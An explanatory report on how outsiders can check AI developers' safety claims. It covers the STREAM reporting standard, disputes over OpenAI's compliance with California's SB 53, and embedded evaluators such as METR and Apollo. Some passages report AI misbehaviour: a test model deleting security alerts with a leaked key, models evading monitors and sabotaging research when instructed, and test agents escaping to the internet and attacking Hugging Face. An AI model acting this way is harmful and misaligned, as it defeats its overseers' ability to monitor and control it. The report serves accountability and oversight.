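### STREAM

In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. STREAM initially covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. Outsiders can also use the standard to judge whether a report has enough detail for them to assess the tests.

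STREAM asks for information under six broad headings. Here they are applied to the virology result in xAI's Grok 4.20 card, on which the model scored 54%:

| What STREAM asks about | What the Grok 4.20 card contains |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat, and what score would indicate danger | An explanation of why laboratory skills matter for bioweapons; no score that would indicate danger |
| How the test was built and graded | The format and a reference to the original paper; no number of questions |
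| How testers drew out the model's abilities | The mode tested, the fact that safeguards were off, and a general statement that the model had access to xAI's internal tools; nothing about which tools it had or about repeated attempts |
| The model's performance | One figure, with no margin of error |
| A human or other baseline | 22% for humans, with a warning that specialists might do better |
| How the developer interpreted the result | "Broadly similar" to Grok 4 and other leading models; no account of what result would have changed its decision |

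The card is strongest on the baseline and weakest on interpretation, where Stein-Perlman's criticism applies. The missing detail affects how readers would interpret Grok 4.20's score of 54% on this virology test. xAI reported Grok 4's score as 60% in November 2025, but the Grok 4.20 card gives it as 55%. The earlier figure covered only questions without images, so the later one may include images, but xAI did not explain the difference. Grok 4.20's score is a clear decline from 60% but almost no change from 55%.

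A developer can satisfy most of the STREAM standard by fully describing a poor test. The standard makes weak evidence easier to recognise, but recognising it still requires expertise in biology.

### Why developers withhold detail

In both of its 2025 frameworks, xAI reserved the right to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It said it might give full versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. The safety reason for redacting is strongest in biology. Developers also have practical reasons to withhold details. Later models may learn the answers to published test questions in training, which makes the questions less useful as tests, and a full description of a filter can help people get around it.

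These are good reasons to keep questions, answers and some details of safeguards private, but much weaker reasons to omit the number of questions, the margin of error, the instructions the model received or the score that would have stopped a release. None of those details would help anyone build a weapon. In 2025, xAI published two ceilings and the rate at which disguised questions got past its filter, so it evidently did not consider such numbers too dangerous to publish at the time.

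## Allegations that OpenAI broke California's law on safety frameworks

xAI broke a voluntary promise in August 2025 when it released a coding model that gave dishonest answers more often than the company's framework allowed. A large developer that did this now could face a penalty in California, because SB 53 requires such companies to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law. OpenAI denied it both times.

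### What the law adds to a document check

SB 53 applies in full to companies that train models above its computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million, counting their affiliates. Four of their duties matter most to anyone comparing documents:

- **Publish a framework.** It must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarises as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.
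- **Follow it.** The company writes its own rules, but they bind it once it has published them.
- **Report at deployment.** The launch report must include a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
- **Make no misleading statements about compliance.** The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, so groups like the Midas Project can't take their accusations to court. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that such penalties do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has prepared to use the new powers. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm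 Jenner & Block, noted that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Before 2026, a gap between a system card and a framework was grounds for criticism. Under SB 53, it is also fairly good evidence of a possible legal breach, because the company wrote both documents and can't easily dispute their contents. To prove a breach, the state would also have to establish which document was the company's framework under the law, what the clause required, and whether the company failed to do something or only failed to publish it. The attorney general is much better placed than outside checkers to settle the last question, because the office can demand internal records.

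### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. OpenAI was not certain that it had the dangerous capabilities these tests are meant to indicate, but could not rule them out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post reported by Fortune (2026). This difference doesn't affect the dispute, because OpenAI wrote in the card that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating.

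The dispute is over which safeguards OpenAI's framework requires. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risk and the required safeguards for each threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI must have security controls, protections against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders, and safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". This last requirement applies to OpenAI's own use of the model, not its release to the public.

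The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered all of these requirements and that OpenAI had not met the one on misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It wrote in the card that it had meant the misalignment safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a later version.

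The two sides disagree less about what OpenAI did. The company had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only asynchronously, so it could detect a harmful action but not block it. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it must show that its safeguards are sufficient. If the clause applied, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not met it. OpenAI did not disclose how many of its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is not quite established that the use was "large-scale". But it described a "large-scale monitoring system" that covered all internal Codex use through standard tools, which a company would be unlikely to need for a small trial.

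OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the relevant row of the table, in the column that describes the risk. That column describes two dangers. The first is that attackers will use the model to carry out more cyberattacks. The second is that a model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which would leave the company unable to control any other risk. The misalignment safeguards clearly respond to the second danger, so one could conclude that a model without such autonomy doesn't need them.

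A separate table in the framework, on risks that OpenAI understands less well, also gives this reading some support. It lists a misalignment safeguards report, for any model rated High or Critical, as a potential response to long-range autonomy. Read alone, that could cover every High model. But the response to a similar risk in the same table refers to a "discovered" capability, which suggests that OpenAI meant these responses to begin only after it had found the capability.

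The text fits the Midas Project's reading better, however. The entry in the safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another. Stronger evidence comes from the appendix that the clause cites, which lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and OpenAI suggests long-range autonomy evaluations as evidence for it. If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, this claim would be useless, because any model it was true of would already be exempt. Under the appendix, demonstrating that a model lacks autonomy is one way for OpenAI to meet the requirement.

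Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Their conclusion is a little too strong, since someone who read only the main table could reasonably be unsure. But the appendix makes it hard to see OpenAI's interpretation as the natural one.

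OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it used the card for the model that had raised the issue to explain what it had meant by the framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy

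Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed the safeguards if the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model did not have it, "based on proxy evaluations and confirmed by internal expert judgments". A proxy evaluation measures something related to an ability when no direct test exists. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. Readers can't check the conclusion because the card gives neither the model's TerminalBench score nor the score that would have counted as autonomy.

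They can look at the card's other results, which are mixed. Several suggest considerable autonomy:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex had completed eight. OpenAI itself thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In one scenario the model set off security alerts, found a key that someone had left in a log, and used it to delete them. It was under instructions to attack, so this isn't evidence of misalignment. But evading monitoring is exactly the ability described in the framework's risk column.
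- CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

Other results support OpenAI. The model failed the hardest scenarios that involved evading defences. The security company Irregular tested it on a separate set of multi-stage cyber operations, and it solved none. In some of Irregular's tests, the model gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

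The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can outperform its rivals and still be far from able to run a cyberattack by itself, and OpenAI had never specified how much autonomy would be enough.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it.

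The biggest problem is that OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. Its hacking tests were fairly detailed but could not rule out High capability, so it assumed the model had reached that level. It had no robust tests of autonomy, and it took the lack of evidence for High capability as a reason to assume the model had not reached it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the clause.

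Judging by the documents, OpenAI probably failed to follow its Preparedness Framework. Whether it broke SB 53 depends on whether that was its framework under the law in February, because in May 2026 it named a different document. In the statements Nolan quotes, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the clause but did not deny that the Preparedness Framework was binding in February. The ban on misleading statements is a weaker basis for a case. OpenAI wrote near the start of the card that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating. This was arguably untrue, but OpenAI disclosed the shortfall and its reasoning later in the card.

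### The missing risk tiers

The newer document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI's new framework commits it to assessing each model in four risk categories and assigning a tier from one to three in each. According to Forlini, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers and no sections that correspond to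 the four categories.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, but did not explain why the tiers are missing.

However, OpenAI promised less in the framework than Forlini's summary suggests. It committed to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defined tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". It also committed to including "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. Test results could satisfy that wording, so OpenAI could assign a tier internally and never publish it without breaking its commitment.

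In some categories the omission also makes little practical difference, because the tiers closely match the ratings that OpenAI does publish:

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High is close to Tier 2, and Critical to Tier 3 | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, defined mainly by biological and chemical threats | High is close to Tier 2, and Critical to Tier 3 | Mostly |
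| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There is no tier to work out |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers part of the risk | No |

For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, which is defined in almost the same words as Tier 3 for cyber offence. Publishing "Tier 3" as well would have given readers almost no new information.

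The Midas Project's complaint is strongest on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no category for it, although it covers AI self-improvement and lists a few related abilities for further research. In the newer framework, OpenAI wrote without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment by launch day. If it made no assessment, it did not follow its framework. This argument holds even if OpenAI never had to publish a tier.

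OpenAI's best answer would be that it published relevant results under other headings, such as Astra's ability to evade monitors when testers told it to. In the overview accompanying the card, OpenAI also said that this risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Those results bear directly on the tiers. A model belongs in Tier 2 for loss of control if it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including by evading monitoring of its reasoning, and if it roughly matches a human expert at complex, sustained tasks. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would count evading a monitor when instructed to, on easier tasks, as reliable, although the tier is meant to record that judgement. It is therefore more accurate to say that OpenAI reported its assessment of loss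 of control for Astra in too little detail to judge than that it left the assessment out. This is a less serious charge than the Midas Project's, but the missing judgement concerns a danger that had become much less hypothetical that summer.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws on AI but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It acted publicly only after AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The office opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office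 also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

The attack revived the February dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could object that an experiment with an unfinished model is a test, not a deployment, and the framework doesn't define the difference. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, six months after promising to clarify the clause.

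SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents. According to Fortune (2026), a company generally has 15 days to alert the state when unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, leads to injury or damage, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI argued in August that the law should also require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation.

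Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, both of which are broader than SB 53. The opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, do not mention SB 53, the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework.

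The older laws have advantages for the state, since SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while in this suit Bonta is also asking for court orders to stop the conduct. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that other laws make unlawful. But the lawsuit is not an official endorsement of either of the Midas Project's accusations.

In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not identify those policies there. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. A document checker also compares what a company said with what it did, but the state has better access to what the company did. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it,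 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Comparing published documents could not have produced that figure. Even the state's access has limits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents, and answered subpoenas largely with already public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegations.

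### How much detail a binding framework should have

Clearer drafting would have prevented much of the argument in both OpenAI disputes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify their claims. Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or a California state agency.

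That kind of verification needs a framework with enough detail to check. But SB 53 also gives companies a reason to include less detail, because they could be penalised for breaking any precise promise. xAI's ceiling on lying would be a greater legal risk today than a phrase like "where appropriate and practicable", which carries almost none.

Companies can also leave their detailed promises out of the document that legally binds them. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from and much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary. The compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

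OpenAI's two frameworks may have a similar effect. The clause on misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute is not in the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, it could argue that SB 53 no longer covers that clause. The state could reply that OpenAI itself says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". Until a court decides, a checker needs to compare each card with both frameworks and say which one the company appears to have broken.

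Gallagher cites a respectable argument for leaving frameworks loose from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI. Ball has argued that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so the law's flexibility is a strength. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies, because even an independent auditor can only confirm that a company has followed its own rules, however weak they are. She prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision.

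A more modest change to the law would let companies choose their own tests and thresholds but require them to define each condition they rely on and publish a conclusion for each category of risk. This would help with disputes like these, because OpenAI would have had to define long-range autonomy before invoking it and give its judgement on loss of control when it launched Astra.

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and SB 53 has inspired similar rules in Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard for the framework itself. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR points out that the code defines this as going beyond best practice. A company that follows a thin framework could comply with California's law without meeting the EU code's standard.

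## Checking claims that governments or outside evaluators tested a model

Journalists, campaigners and researchers can't demand a company's internal records, as California's attorney general can, so they depend on outsiders whom the developer has given access. Developers often write in a model card that an external evaluator (a government institute, another company or a nonprofit) tested the model. That statement alone tells a reader very little, because it could describe a month of specialist work with the safeguards switched off or an afternoon with the finished product a week after launch.

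### What "externally tested" leaves open

A checker needs seven facts to judge such a claim:

1. Who did the testing?
2. Did they do it before or after the public got the model?
3. Which version did they have?
4. How long did they have it?
5. What could they see and use?
6. Which risks did they test for?
7. May they publish their findings, and can the developer cut or delay them?

If a developer names the tester, readers can look up its record and ask it questions. They could do neither with the anonymous evaluators in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro.

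When a model was tested determines whether the results could have affected its release. OpenAI disclosed in its 2024 GPT-4o system card that METR and Apollo Research evaluated the model after its text version was released, so their findings could not have stopped that launch.

Developers may keep training a model until shortly before launch, so a tester might receive an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) that behaves differently from the released model. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. With only the checkpoints, the assessors could not have been sure that their results applied to the released model.

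The length of a test matters for much the same reason. Finding nothing in a week is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in a month, and METR had only a week with GPT-4.5.

A tester who works through the API, the programming interface that customers use, can see what a model does but not how the company trained it. The software around the model also affects test results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that a good "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent, could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. A tester who examines only the bare model may underestimate what the product can do.

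Developers are often fairly specific about which risks outside evaluators tested. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and oversight subversion, laboratory planning, and offensive cybersecurity. A checker can compare this list with the risks in the company's framework. This comparison is useful because a developer could call its model "externally tested" even if it had commissioned only the cybersecurity tests.

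### Where outsiders find the answers

The tester's own publications are usually the best source. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to its past risk assessments, its reviews of developers' assessments and its reports on particular models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the firm's work for system cards. According to its entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, Apollo assessed the model for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the model's users or developers don't share), and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. If a developer claims a test that the tester doesn't list, the claim may still be true, since the tester may have agreed not to disclose the test, but the mismatch is a good reason to ask about it.

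Journalists can ask the developer directly about outside testing. A refusal to answer is also useful, because they can report the date on which the company had a chance to explain. The Future of Life Institute's survey made evasion harder by giving companies a fixed set of answers, including that they had commissioned no outside testing before deployment. OpenAI answered that it had commissioned such testing, and named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

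Ministers must reply to parliamentary questions, but they can answer a broad question with a general statement of policy, as Feryal Clark did when asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro. If she had been asked what date UK AISI first received the model, she would have found it harder to reply that way, though she could still have cited confidentiality.

Successive versions of a model card show when a claim about testing first appeared, though not when the testing took place.

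### UK AISI's access to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Gemini 2.5 Pro case involved all of these methods except checking the tester's own publications. Google first mentioned "third party external testers", without naming them, in the card of 28 April 2025. The card published 12 days earlier did not mention outside testing. The testers may have done their work between the two cards, or Google may have left it out of the first card, which was short. According to PauseAI, Google's technical reports up to June did not name the testers either.

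In August, just before the parliamentarians' letter came out, Google told TIME that UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model. UK AISI got the model only after its release on 25 March.

In Google's main statement, however, a spokesperson said that the company's models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before its public release. The statement is defensible only because Google considered the model still in development when anyone could already use it.

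Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments covers assessing risks before deployment. UK AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro too late to produce any results before 25 March, so Google can't have considered any by then.

UK AISI's delayed access does not prove that Google skipped its own tests or that no outsider had the model early. TIME's account gives no dates for the other three testers, and a company can hire a private testing firm without involving a government. Some of Google's critics thought it very likely that everyone else had to wait too, which is plausible, especially since the first model card did not mention outside testers. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments also mentions a company's "home government", which for Google is arguably the American one, and TIME did not report whether the US institute had access.

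The argument about the spirit of the commitment is stronger. Governments set up institutes like UK AISI largely to find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and an institute that gets a model after launch can't do that. It can still find problems for the developer to fix and inform decisions about the next version. Google might describe testing done after launch as "pre-deployment" if UK AISI finished before the model became generally available in June, so a checker should ask for the date of the testing instead of relying on that label.

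By August Google had explained who was involved but had said very little about how they were involved, which paragraph VIII asks developers to explain. The disclosure also raises the possibility that UK AISI did not yet have the model in April, when Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testing. If so, Google could have complied by replying "not yet".

### Anthropic's and METR's accounts of the same models

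Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a better-documented case. Anthropic published a system card, a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its developer's work, and a wider risk report. METR, an outside evaluator, published reviews of the sabotage report and part of the wider one.

For its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) used the system card, outside research, early results from unreleased tests, and its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete. It had not made that measurement for the review. METR also saw passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed whether the removals were justified. Anthropic could truthfully have said that METR had tested the model and reviewed its safety, but a reader might have wrongly concluded that METR designed its tests to check Anthropic's argument.

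The two accounts differ most on whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that this risk was "very low". In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, though METR could have thought the risk was low for other reasons. METR also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers can therefore see what METR objected to and what changed afterwards, which is rare.

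A bare claim that a model was tested can leave out a lot, as METR's account of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, shows. In June 2026, before the model's release, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It called the evaluation preliminary and said a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

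The table applies the seven questions to METR's summary and to what Google told TIME:

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google's statement | Claude Mythos 5, from METR's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and perhaps others | METR |
| Before or after release? | UK AISI after; no dates for the others | Before |
| Which version? | Not given | Not given beyond the model's name |
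| For how long? | Not given | Not given, but METR wanted more time |
| With what access? | Not given | API access and a little information from Anthropic |
| For which risks? | Not given | Mainly the automation of research and development |
| Could the tester publish? | Not given | METR published its own summary |

METR's short summary answers five of the seven questions, while Google's statement answers one and part of another. This is partly because Google was replying to a reporter, while METR was describing its own work. But Google could also have given the details in any of several editions of the model card.

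### Why government testers often can't confirm or deny

Google disclosed that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro late. UK AISI itself did not announce that it had received the model. Government institutes often leave disclosure to the developer because they test unreleased models by agreement with it. An unreleased model's existence, abilities and launch date are valuable to competitors, and an institute that revealed them might not get the next model.

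Although METR is a nonprofit, its rules give an idea of how strict this secrecy can be. At the strictest of METR's six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, what the unreleased model can do and when the evaluation will take place, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

Governments have further reasons not to comment. Their tests for weapons risks may draw on classified knowledge, and a detailed finding could help an attacker. Also, if an institute confirmed every test it had carried out, people could infer from a "no comment" that it hadn't tested the model in question. The simplest way to avoid this is to refuse in all cases, so a checker shouldn't treat an institute's refusal to comment as evidence either way.

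The developer is usually freer to answer, and the Seoul commitments place the duty to explain on the company. OpenAI, for example, included CAISI's findings on GPT-5.3-Codex in that model's system card. But the company can then choose what the public learns. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant. A reader who sees favourable results from a government institute can't be sure there were no unfavourable ones.

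### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Both companies had come under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish their reasoning and conclusions.

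Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has compared them to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

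Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The known terms vary:

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its models | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
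| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI can request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |
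| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings; the same general terms |

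The power to delay publication has a reasonable purpose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies time to repair a flaw before describing it in public. But a delay could also keep a finding from being published until after a model's launch, too late to help users or officials decide whether the model should be released.

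Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave an unusually full account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve the staff, but neither they nor Transluce accept payment from the company. Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

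Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limitation because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in testing. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but does not have to publish them.

Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

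Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx valued interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

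Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, given Transluce's description of its access. The programme may well satisfy the White House accord of September 2026, which only asks each company to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire turned down.

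Both companies choose their own evaluators. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts, but a company in trouble could choose a more lenient evaluator and describe the result in the same words.

### What METR saw that the public could not

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what even limited access of this kind can add. In the misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm that misaligned models might cause.

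*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company that quoted only METR's agreement that the risk was low would leave out these reservations, which matter more than the agreement because models' abilities were growing quickly.

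METR had read the internal version of the report, which includes examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore probably have rated the monitoring too highly, and could not have corrected the mistake from Anthropic's other publications.

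Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they depended on Anthropic's account of the facts. They wrote it under terms that predated METR's employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

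METR had much greater access and reached a more worrying conclusion about a related risk, but it could show the public less of its evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's quick test of Mythos 5 in June had found progress roughly in line with the trend.

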